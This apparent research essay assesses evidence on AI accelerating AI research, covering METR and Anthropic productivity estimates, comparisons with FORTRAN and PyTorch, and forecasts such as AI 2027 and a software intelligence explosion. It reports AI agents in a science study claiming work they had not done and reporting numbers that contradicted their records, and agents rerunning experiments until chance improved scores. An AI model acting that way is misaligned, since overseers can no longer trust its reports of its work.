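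One possible explanation for the recent acceleration is a change in training methods. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the 2024 speedup among leading models was OpenAI's and came with reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's rate of improvement doubled only in late 2025, possibly because it adopted the same kind of training later. METR's view is partly consistent with this explanation. Lorica reports that METR thinks factors other than AI help probably mattered more in late 2025, but credits AI with most of the acceleration since.

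Another factor is experiment compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that when researchers become more productive, their company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Counting this extra compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. On Greenblatt's figures, doubling overall progress takes an uplift of 5.3x if experiment compute grows at its usual rate, but only 2.5x if experiment compute is also 2.5x above its trend. That would match Kwa's estimate.

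Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from the incentive, so the argument depends on that guess being right. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to see how AI companies allocate their computing power. Figures going back to 2024 would show whether Anthropic's researchers got more computing power at the same time as better agents.

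## Is AI the next programming tool or a different kind of change?

The estimates of Anthropic's speedup are for 2026. Projecting them forward means deciding how much weight to give earlier tools such as FORTRAN and PyTorch, each of which raised productivity once and left the rest of the job to people.

### People moved to the work that remained

Backus called his 1958 paper on FORTRAN *Automatic Programming*. At the time, programming meant writing out a machine's instructions, which the compiler did automatically. That description has fallen out of use because "programming" now means the work that compilers leave to people.

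Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects the same to happen with AI. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a conference talk, he describes successive waves of tools since machine code, each raising productivity nearly tenfold, while employment in software engineering grew roughly 10,000-fold because much more code became worth writing. The measured historical gains are smaller, mostly 1.5x to 5x, but they support his point that better tools did not leave programmers without work.

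Narayanan divides software work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging it, and delivering something that its makers understand and can maintain. He thinks AI speeds up only the writing and debugging, which was perhaps a third of the work. By Amdahl's law, that limits the overall gain to 1.5x. He also thinks the other two parts are growing.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a similar argument about his own field in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. While he was a doctoral student, from 2017 to 2022, there was great excitement about AutoML, methods for automatically choosing a model's design and settings, but it never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but he thinks the field will still need top researchers for their intuition and ability to manage complexity.

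### A compiler that compiles itself

Programmers have long been able to use a compiler to translate its own source code, because a compiler is itself a program. This makes compilers a useful test of the idea of an intelligence explosion. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang disputes that idea in his New Yorker essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", as Olsen recounts in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*.

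Suppose a programmer writes a new compiler with better translation rules, so that the programs it produces run three times as fast as before.

1. The old compiler translates the new one. The result produces fast programs but runs slowly itself, because the old compiler made it.
2. This slow copy translates the same text again. The new result produces fast programs and also runs three times as fast.
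3. The fast copy translates the text once more and produces an exact copy of itself.

The improvement stops there. It all came from the rules that the programmer wrote, and going further requires someone to think of better rules.

The comparison shows that applying a tool to itself isn't enough to cause runaway improvement. But coding agents can propose new methods, while a compiler can only follow its rules. Karpathy's agent, for example, found 20 ways to train a small model faster. Whether agents' improvement runs away depends on whether each advance makes the next one easier to find by more than enough to offset the easy ones running out.

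In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, published in AI Prospects, Eric Drexler puts AI in the same series as earlier tools and still expects progress to compound. He treats automatic differentiation, AutoML and language models as successive steps in automating AI research, with people connecting the parts. He thinks removing one bottleneck brings only a small gain, but removing all of them would be revolutionary.

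### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) gave the continuity view its best-known name in *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species.

Their argument is mainly about how long a technology takes to change an economy. Better models have to become products, people have to start using them, and organisations then have to rearrange their work. Narayanan thinks the last stage takes decades. For example, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. It took about 40 years to work out that electricity could power any part of a factory, so owners could lay out the building around an assembly line. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, quotes Narayanan as saying that even self-improving AI would not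 be an exception to such patterns.

This argument is stronger for the economy than for AI research, because a leading AI company can rearrange its work far more easily than a hospital or factory. Toner and colleagues note that such a company's researchers know their models well, and that it can develop those models specifically to help with its own research.

Narayanan also concedes that AI is much better at tasks whose results a computer can check, and that self-improving AI could soon bring large gains in speed and efficiency. Algorithmic progress is a gain in efficiency, so someone could agree with him about jobs and still expect AI research to speed up several-fold.

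### What is different about agents

One argument that AI is a different kind of change is that an agent can work out the steps of a task for itself, while a compiler performs one step that its makers defined in advance. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little else. Claude tested one setting after another, found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which Anthropic estimates would normally have taken two to three days. By May 2026 Claude was succeeding at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks it was given, up from about 26% half a year earlier, although another copy of Claude judged whether it had succeeded.

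Agents also improve without anyone building a new tool for each job. Anthropic tests every new model on the same task, making a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedups depend on how inefficient the starting program was, but the comparison between models is fair. Coding agents also help with other work. At OpenAI, their use for technical help and for monitoring training runs grew markedly between January and August 2026, as did their use for code.

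Narayanan's team, however, tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability, which includes succeeding consistently at the same task, rose by only five or ten percentage points. A compiler that translated a program correctly nine times out of ten would have been useless. People have to check an agent's work, which limits how much of a job they can hand over.

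The speed of AI adoption is limited evidence that AI is a different kind of change, because FORTRAN spread almost as fast. Claude came to write most of Anthropic's code within about 15 months, and FORTRAN reached majority use on the IBM 704 in about a year and a half. Both groups of users were small and technical, and Anthropic's staff had the advantage of making the tool themselves.

The most important difference is that AI companies use agents to improve the agents. Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecasts that leading companies' effective workforces will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands as agents join them, and that these workers will become more capable every month. A passage that Willison (2026) quotes describes the same loop. It predicts that Claude will find "compute multipliers" by itself, which are methods that get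 more out of each unit of computation, and that they will "stack", so that each one adds to the effect of those before it.

There are reasons to expect less than this. The innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave much less together than multiplying their separate gains would predict. Lambert doubts that a large workforce of agents would be as useful as its size suggests. He thinks a researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents and some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Agents could eventually assign the tasks themselves, but he expects that they would also struggle to think of enough useful ones, partly because copies of similar models tend to come up with similar ideas.

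### Is judgement the scarce part?

Anthropic accepts that Claude is still much weaker at choosing goals than at carrying them out. It argues that this weakness matters less than people think, because ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and agents are good at that work.

The breakdown by Gundlach and colleagues fits this argument poorly because just two changes account for most of the gain they estimate. But one of them, the 2022 correction to how developers split computation between model size and training data, came from training hundreds of models of different sizes and comparing them. An agent might be able to do that today if someone told it to investigate the split.

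Even if people always had to choose the direction, research could speed up a lot. If choosing took 5% of a researcher's time and agents did everything else instantly, the researcher uplift would be 20x, and with Greenblatt's weights algorithmic progress would be about 5 times as fast. If choosing and checking together took 30%, the uplift would be only 3.3x.

Anthropic tested Claude's judgement using records of its researchers' work. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed a model the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the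 time. If four in five of a researcher's decisions are strong, Mythos Preview would do better on about 29% of all decisions. This would help a researcher who can recognise the better suggestions, but it would not justify leaving the decisions to the model.

Tests of whole projects give mixed results. In one safety project at Anthropic, AI agents recovered 97% of the gap between a weak method and an ideal one, while two human researchers had recovered 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

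Agents did much worse when they had to come up with a new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. Each model had 3,000 GPU hours. Sol apparently copied older methods, and it achieved at most 15% of the paper's gain after the researchers adjusted for its slower training. Fable 5 achieved none. Both repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training also failed to match it, so the agents were weak at carrying out ideas as well as at coming up with them.

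Kapoor's team gave an agent the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each, and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a Nature news report, reports scores of 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. The agent ran hundreds of experiments competently, but it settled on a hypothesis too early, did not go back when a method failed and judged its own work too leniently.

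Results from other sciences are similar. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine leading agents wrote 135 follow-up papers on problems set by scientists at American national laboratories. None of the papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had not done or reported numbers that contradicted its records. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) describes a study in which 900 agents in 35 laboratories did rigorous research, but their work was less original than people's and they still needed human guidance.

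But the gap may be closing. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. They also cite a claim that AI's ability to direct its own experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. AI has also recently solved some extremely hard open problems in mathematics, so it is hard to argue that models lack originality altogether. However, a computer can check a proof, and nobody has an equally quick way to check whether a research question is worth asking.

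### Four patterns

Experts at a July 2025 workshop often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds. Toner and colleagues' workshop report, published in January 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes four of these pictures.

| Pattern | What happens | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Growing multiplier, explosion | AI does more and more of the research, and the gain rises from perhaps 20% to 10x, 100x and beyond | Each new model raises the AI progress multiplier by more than the last, without unusual growth in computing power |
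| Growing multiplier, fizzle | AI does more and more of the research, but the results are too small to keep the cycle going | Agents do most of the work, including design, while models improve no faster |
| Amdahl's law | AI speeds up some tasks, and the others hold back the whole | Agents get faster at their tasks, but researcher uplift levels off and people spend their time on the same few remaining tasks |
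| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do | People's time moves to tasks that were not on earlier lists, even if progress is fast |

The last column is partly an inference, because the workshop report proposes indicators without matching each one to a pattern.

In the short run, earlier tools followed Amdahl's law. At General Motors, for instance, FORTRAN cut the total cost of programming by much less than it cut coding effort. Over decades, the tools followed the expanding-pie pattern, as people wrote larger programs that created new work, such as coordinating the 1,400 developers of Windows 2000. No earlier tool set off an explosion. The steady rate of algorithmic progress after Theano and PyTorch looks a little like a fizzle, but those libraries never took over a growing share of the research.

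Early on, it is hard to tell whether agents can do a fixed share of the job or a growing one. Suppose each new generation of agents is twice as fast as the last at the tasks it can do. Those tasks might always make up 70% of the job, or their share might rise from 70% to 75%, 85%, 95% and 99%.

| Generation | Speed on automated tasks | Researcher uplift if the share stays at 70% | Researcher uplift if the share grows |
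|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x | 1.5x | 1.5x |
| 2 | 4x | 2.1x | 2.3x |
| 3 | 8x | 2.6x | 3.9x |
| 4 | 16x | 2.9x | 9.1x |
| 5 | 32x | 3.1x | 24x |

No existing measurement could distinguish 2.1x from 2.3x. METR's own staff disagree about whether Anthropic's uplift this spring was nearer 1.6x or 2.5x.

### Evidence that both sides can explain away

Toner and colleagues found that people expecting fast progress and people expecting slow progress could each explain why contrary evidence would not matter. At the time of the workshop, for example, models were poor at using a mouse and keyboard. Someone expecting slow progress could attribute this to limited intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer and predict a sudden improvement once somebody fixed it. When AI automates more tasks, people expecting fast progress predict that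 the rest will follow, while people expecting slow progress reply that the automated tasks were unusually easy to specify and check.

The 2026 tests have already drawn this kind of response. Some experts blamed part of the agent's failure in Kapoor's test on the software around it and thought tighter controls would help. Owen and Bye think AI is far from automating AI research, but also that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Neither reply is unreasonable, but each side needs to say in advance what result would change its mind.

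Researchers can now roughly measure three of the differences between agents and earlier tools. Success rates on tasks of different lengths show how much of a job agents can take over. Giving successive models the same test shows how fast agents improve, and usage records show how quickly people adopt them. Usage is the easiest to measure but the least informative, since a widely used tool can still leave the hardest part of the work to people.

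It is much harder to measure how much AI is improving itself. METR (2026) notes many reports of AI contributing to difficult optimisation problems, including some in AI research, but adds that people mostly report the successes and that the contributions are hard to compare with human effort. The speed at which models improve is a better measure, but it doesn't show how much of any acceleration is due to AI.

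Judgement has become easier to test. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for generating research ideas or setting research strategy. The tests by Owen and Bye, Kapoor's team and Welleck begin to cover ideas, but not strategy. Toner and colleagues warn that AI may show little progress on the most advanced tasks until shortly before full automation. They suggest watching how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments and then to proposing them.

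Records of how researchers spend their time could help distinguish the expanding pie from Amdahl's law. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning was still a minimal share of what agents wrote, and people set the priorities. Its November report also covers how researchers spend their time. If OpenAI used the same list of tasks across several generations of models, the records would show whether people were still doing the same remaining work, had moved on to new kinds of work, or were running out of work that only they could do.

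## How do forecasts of fast AI-driven acceleration fare against this evidence?

In April 2025, five forecasters published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which a fictional American company automates its own research. By December 2027 the company has built superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year for AI that can do almost everything people can, though their median dates were somewhat later. The scenario gives AI progress multipliers for particular dates, so its early figures can now be compared with what happened.

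| Date in the scenario | Stage | AI progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI helps human researchers | 1.13x |
| December 2025 | AI helps human researchers | 1.3x |
| End of 2026 | AI helps human researchers | 1.9x |
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder | 5x |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | 25x |
| November 2027 | Superintelligent AI researcher | 250x |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | 2,000x |

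The figures for 2025 were rough guesses. Five current or former researchers at leading AI companies had given the forecasters estimates from about 1.05x to 2x, with a median of 1.2x. The forecasters chose slightly lower figures, partly because they thought researchers tend to forget how much scarce computing power limits the benefit of faster work.

### Where the later multipliers came from

Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superhuman coder as an AI that matches a company's best coder on AI research tasks, works 30 times as fast and is cheap enough to run 30 copies for every human researcher. They assume it makes coding about 100 times as fast. To get from there to 5x for research, they estimated how a company could use so much cheap code to get more from its computers:

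- It could give most of its computers to one urgent project at a time, because that project would never have to stop and wait for code (1.5x to 3x).
- It could run smaller experiments (1.2x to 2x).
- It could catch bugs before a run and stop failed runs early (1.2x to 2x).
- It could test more things in each experiment (1.1x to 1.5x).

They then took off up to 20% because copies of one AI would share blind spots. Multiplying the estimates gives 5.8x, which they lowered to 5x.

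That is on the high side. If researchers spend half their time on code, the Cobb-Douglas function converts a 100x coding speedup into a 10x researcher uplift, which Greenblatt's weights convert into 3.5x faster algorithmic progress. Using Amdahl's law instead of Cobb-Douglas lowers the speedup in algorithmic progress to about 1.5x.

In the past, combined gains have usually come to less than their product, which is also a reason to distrust the multiplication. A similar gap appeared in a survey that Kokotajlo and Lifland used. Five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated how much a huge AI workforce would speed up progress. Their direct answers averaged about 5x, but their estimates for each source of speedup multiplied to an average of 14x.

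A list of separate gains came to 417x for the superhuman AI researcher, which can also choose and interpret experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this was too high and used surveys instead. They began with human researchers who work 30 times as fast but share the same computers, so each has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. They guessed from informal polls that this would cut each researcher's efficiency to 22%, leaving a gain of about 7x. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best researcher, then roughly halved the result for lack of diversity, which gave 26x.

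A second calculation, from the survey of five employees, gave 24x. The agreement between the two calculations is weaker evidence than it seems, because both use the same factor of 2.5, which comes from asking eight friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The most important poll about computing power had six respondents, and Kokotajlo and Lifland adjusted the median answer by judgement.

The last two multipliers are extrapolated from differences between typical and excellent human researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that people working without AI would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one, and another 95 years to reach superintelligence. The multipliers shorten these times to about four months and two months. Forecasters at the firm FutureSearch expected the first step to take about a year.

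No earlier tool took over the whole research job, and no trial has tested an AI that could, so evidence from past tools and trials cannot confirm or refute the forecast multipliers of 25x and above. It is relevant to the 5x multiplier for coding and the path up to it.

### Later, then sooner

In May 2025, about five weeks after publication, Lifland changed the model in response to feedback. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* notes that this made his dates noticeably but not greatly later. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, made a larger revision by replacing its forecasting model. With Lifland's estimates as inputs, the new *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecast a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than a comparable version of the old model.

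About two of those five years came from expecting AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The old model had assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research once, methods would keep improving twice as fast forever, even though improvements get harder to find. It also overestimated how much partly capable AI would speed up research, in part because of a bug. The other three years came in roughly equal parts from including experiment compute, expecting slower growth in computing power and staff, and updating other estimates.

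AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. AI's effect on research was behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters now thought it had been smaller in early 2025 than they had assumed. AI Futures Project later explained that METR's slowdown trial had not come out when they wrote the scenario. They thought AI was helping about as much at the end of 2025 as they had originally assumed it was at the start.

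The forecast dates then moved earlier again. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

In August he used a method that depends directly on productivity evidence. He estimated that AI made coding 2x as fast at AI companies, that the gain above 1x was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to about 20x. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder at about May 2028. He treated 1.04x, the lower figure from METR's second trial, as something like a lower bound for current coding speed. Starting from 1.04x, the gain needs almost nine doublings,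 which moves the date to 2030.

The trial results can therefore change the forecast date by about two years. The assumption of steady doubling matters even more, and no evidence from past tools supports it.

### The figures for 2026

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates much earlier in response to METR's November assessment of Anthropic. They calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7x as fast, five months ahead of the scenario. Taking METR's 1.9x and attributing 80% of the increase to AI gives roughly the same figure.

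The next table converts several estimates for 2026 into the scenario's measure, which covers only algorithmic progress. The conversion uses Greenblatt's weights and his estimate that algorithms supply two-thirds of overall progress. The last column interpolates between the scenario's figures for the end of 2025 and the end of 2026.

| Estimate for 2026 | Reported figure | AI progress multiplier it implies | *AI 2027* at that date |
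|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff survey, March | 4x researcher uplift | 2.1x | 1.4x |
| Greenblatt's guess, April | 1.55x researcher uplift | 1.3x | 1.5x |
| Kwa, second quarter | 2.5x researcher uplift | 1.7x | 1.5x |
| METR, October, Anthropic's models | 1.9x overall, 80% of the increase due to AI | 2.1x | 1.8x |
| METR, October, all developers' models | 1.4x overall, same share due to AI | 1.5x | 1.8x |
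| Anthropic staff, autumn, informal | 12x researcher uplift | 3.9x | 1.8x |

The scenario measures its speedups relative to older AI systems rather than no AI, so its figures should be slightly lower than the other estimates. Most of those estimates are still close to the scenario's figures. This makes the scenario's first two years more credible, after the 2025 trials had made them less so.

It is less clear whether reality is ahead of the scenario or behind it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's 95% interval for the 1.9x figure as 1.5x to 2.8x. With the same 80% share, that implies an AI progress multiplier between 1.6x and 3.2x. The lower estimate from all developers' models would put reality several months behind the scenario. METR says the two estimates may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because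 its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. If less than half of the acceleration came from AI, as Tadepalli argues, the multiplier would be below 1.7x, slightly behind the scenario.

Lifland and colleagues had not expected a figure as high as 1.7x. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given it a chance of less than 4%. They concluded that the model was wrong, but the measurement could also have been wrong. Suppose METR would report a figure this high 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were not. Someone who fully trusted the model's 4% should raise that probability only to about 14%. Lifland and colleagues presumably trusted METR more than this, or their own model less. Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to decide whether to doubt the model or the measurement.

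They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Several simple extrapolations give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Most of these start from Anthropic's recent pace, its staff's reports of their own productivity or its chart of how many research tasks it has automated, so they are not independent confirmations. If those figures are misleading, most of the extrapolations will be wrong in the same direction.

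The scenario's next step, from a 1.9x multiplier in December 2026 to 5x in March 2027, is also much larger than the steps that have proved roughly right so far. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which makes such a jump possible but is not evidence that it will happen.

### A race between labour and difficulty

The old *AI 2027* model was wrong because it left out how improvements get harder to find. Forethought, a research organisation, puts that difficulty at the centre of its forecast of a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without more hardware. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts from AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This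 multiplies research labour by 900 while the number of computers stays fixed.

From then on, better software means more labour. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can do twice as much research. This speeds up progress by a factor of 2^p, where p is less than 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to share computers for experiments. But the next doubling of efficiency is also 2^β times as hard to achieve as the last. If one doubling takes a time T, the next takes:

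T × 2^(β − p)

Progress accelerates if p is larger than β, because each doubling takes less time than the one before, and slows down if β is larger. Davidson and Houlden define r = p/β, so progress accelerates when r > 1. They estimate that r is probably between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and that progress has about a 60% chance of accelerating at first.

For example, if p is 0.3, multiplying labour by 900 makes progress 7.7x as fast, close to their median estimate of 8x. They assume that software efficiency has recently doubled every three months, so with an 8x speedup the first doubling takes about 11 days. Twenty doublings would have taken five years at the old pace.

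| r | Change in time from one doubling to the next | Length of the 20th doubling | Time for all 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15% longer | 159 days | 3.2 years |
| 1 | None | 11 days | 7.5 months |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 6 days | 5.5 months |
| 2 | 10% shorter | 1.6 days | 3.3 months |

If r stayed at 1.2, the doublings would get shorter so quickly that the software would become infinitely efficient after 11 months. That is impossible, so Davidson and Houlden add a ceiling and make r fall towards zero as software approaches it. They guess that the ceiling is between a million and ten million billion times the starting efficiency. With a ceiling 36 doublings away, or about 70 billion times the starting efficiency, the doublings get shorter until about the seventh and then lengthen. The first year brings about 23 doublings, equal to almost six years of software progress at the old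 pace.

Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of all AI progress, so six years of software progress equals three years of overall progress. After running their model many times with different inputs, they estimate a probability of about 60% that more than three years of overall progress would happen in less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years of progress would. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact figures.

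Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, both formerly of Epoch AI, doubt that such an explosion would raise efficiency more than tenfold. A tenfold gain is only 3.3 doublings, or about ten months of software progress at the old pace. If they are right, AI research would get one short burst of progress, much smaller than the compressed years in the table.

Productivity evidence can test, at least indirectly, the initial speedup from fully automating research, which Davidson and Houlden put at 2x to 32x. If METR's figures for Anthropic are right, algorithmic progress there is already about 2.1x as fast with people still doing part of the work, so the bottom of that range now looks too low. But if labour is a poor substitute for computing power, the initial speedup could not go much higher. Davidson and Houlden's model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between the two. At an elasticity of 0.5,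 and with Greenblatt's weights, even unlimited labour would give only about 2.2x.

The evidence on r is much weaker. Davidson and Houlden base their estimate partly on how fast algorithms improved as the research workforce grew. If much of that improvement came from training larger models, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, researchers contributed less to it and the estimate of r is too high. The trials don't help estimate r, because they compare a person's speed with and without a fixed tool. Earlier programming tools provide almost no evidence about r either, since a compiler did not produce more compiler designers. The forecast of an explosion is therefore about as credible as it was before the 2026 measurements, though AI has come closer to the point where the explosion would begin.

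### A gain that fades and a gain that lasts

The same equations show what a tool like FORTRAN would do to AI research. Suppose a new tool doubles the pace of software progress once, while the number of researchers and their computing power keep growing just fast enough to maintain the old pace. If β is 0.25, as it is when p is 0.3 and r is 1.2, progress is 2x as fast at first. But the faster researchers use up the easy improvements sooner, so the speedup falls to 1.33x after a year and 1.14x after two. The pace eventually returns to what it was, with the field four doublings, or one year of normal software progress, ahead of where it would have been.

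This may be why AutoML and PyTorch did not visibly change the rate of algorithmic progress. It also means agents must keep getting more useful just to keep AI research at twice its old pace. Cotra makes this point about Anthropic, whose human workforce is growing no faster than before. Agents will look like a powerful version of earlier tools if AI progress there slows to about 1.3x its old pace by late 2027, but not if it stays at 2x or speeds up.

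But a lasting speedup would not prove that an explosion had begun. Davidson's calculator estimates what happens after AI takes over all the research if r is below 1. The research workforce then grows with the company's computing power rather than through hiring, which is normally much slower. Better software also adds labour, which improves the software further, but each round adds less than the one before. The gain from this loop is proportional to 1/(1 − r), so raising r from 0.5 to 0.75 doubles it. Davidson's quick best guess is that software progress would settle at 3.3x its old pace and overall progress at 2.1x.

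Anthropic's 1.9x is already close to that, although people still set its research agenda. Either Davidson's guess is too low or part of Anthropic's present speed is temporary. Three or four more quarters of data should help determine which is true, provided Anthropic also publishes how much computing power its experiments use.

### The eight-hour argument

Greenblatt made a more moderate forecast in 2025. He expected that in a little over a year, AI would be able to complete about half of the self-contained engineering tasks that take a person at an AI company eight hours. He argued that this would change engineering a great deal but shorten the time until full automation only a little.

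He thought such AI would be about as useful as doubling engineers' speed, and very unlikely to be more useful than quadrupling it. He then allowed for other research work, experiment compute and algorithms' share of AI progress, which he put at about 55%. He calculated that a 2x gain in engineering speeds up overall progress by at most 1.2x, and a 4x gain by at most 1.5x. His central estimate was 1.15x, with a 15% chance of more than 2x.

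As a check, he drew a curve between the present and a future superhuman coder. He assumed that AI was already making overall progress 1.05x as fast, and that a superhuman coder was five years away at the normal pace and would make it 3.6x as fast:

Speedup after Y years of normal progress = 1 + 0.05 × 52^(Y/5)

This gives a speedup of 1.14x after 1.3 years and 1.24x after two. When he let the faster progress feed back into the calculation, the superhuman coder arrived after about 3.5 years instead of five, but the speedup still took three years to pass 2x.

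The argument fits the history of programming tools better than the other forecasts do. It starts with a gain of about the size that compilers and terminals brought, then reduces that gain at each step between a coding task and the finished product. General Motors' experience with FORTRAN followed the same pattern.

It has fared less well against the measurements of 2026. His timing for the agents was close. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October 2026, a little short of the standard he had set for roughly the end of the year. But METR's assessment implies that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7x as fast that month, far above his 1.15x. His curve reaches 1.7x only after 3.3 years of normal progress. METR's estimate from all developers' models is closer to his figure, implying about 1.3x. The task results come from OpenAI and the 1.7x estimate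 from Anthropic, so together they don't show directly how much eight-hour agents speed up a company's research.

Greenblatt has since changed his mind about part of this. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI can handle programming tasks about 20 times as long as those in METR's test suite if the results are cheap and easy to check. He had expected them to be about 4 times as long. AI does worse on typical tasks inside AI companies than on METR's, by a factor of two or three. He concluded that AI is useful at a lower level of general ability than he had thought, and expected faster progress in 2026. According to a summary of the post, *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, he raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from 15% to 30%.

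His revision fits the evidence on code review. If checking takes much of the time that agents save, agents should help most with tasks that a computer can check. AI companies can choose to do more of these tasks, so a forecast based on their old mix will be too low. The general argument that faster engineering produces a much smaller gain in overall progress still holds, but his figures were probably too low.

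### Surveys of forecasters

There seems to be no large survey of forecasts for an AI progress multiplier, but surveys on related questions show which way people tend to be wrong. Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project and the website AI Digest analysed one in which people predicted AI progress during 2025. The median respondent overestimated the best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of the year, predicting 88% when thersult was 81%. The same respondents underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

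Forecasts about the more distant future depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey, AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the automation of every occupation. An AI that could do every task could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year difference probably comes from the wording.

Well-known commentators moved their forecasts to earlier dates after METR's assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects very rapid progress very soon. He also notes that there are many sceptics. These forecasts add little to METR's evidence because they are largely reactions to it.
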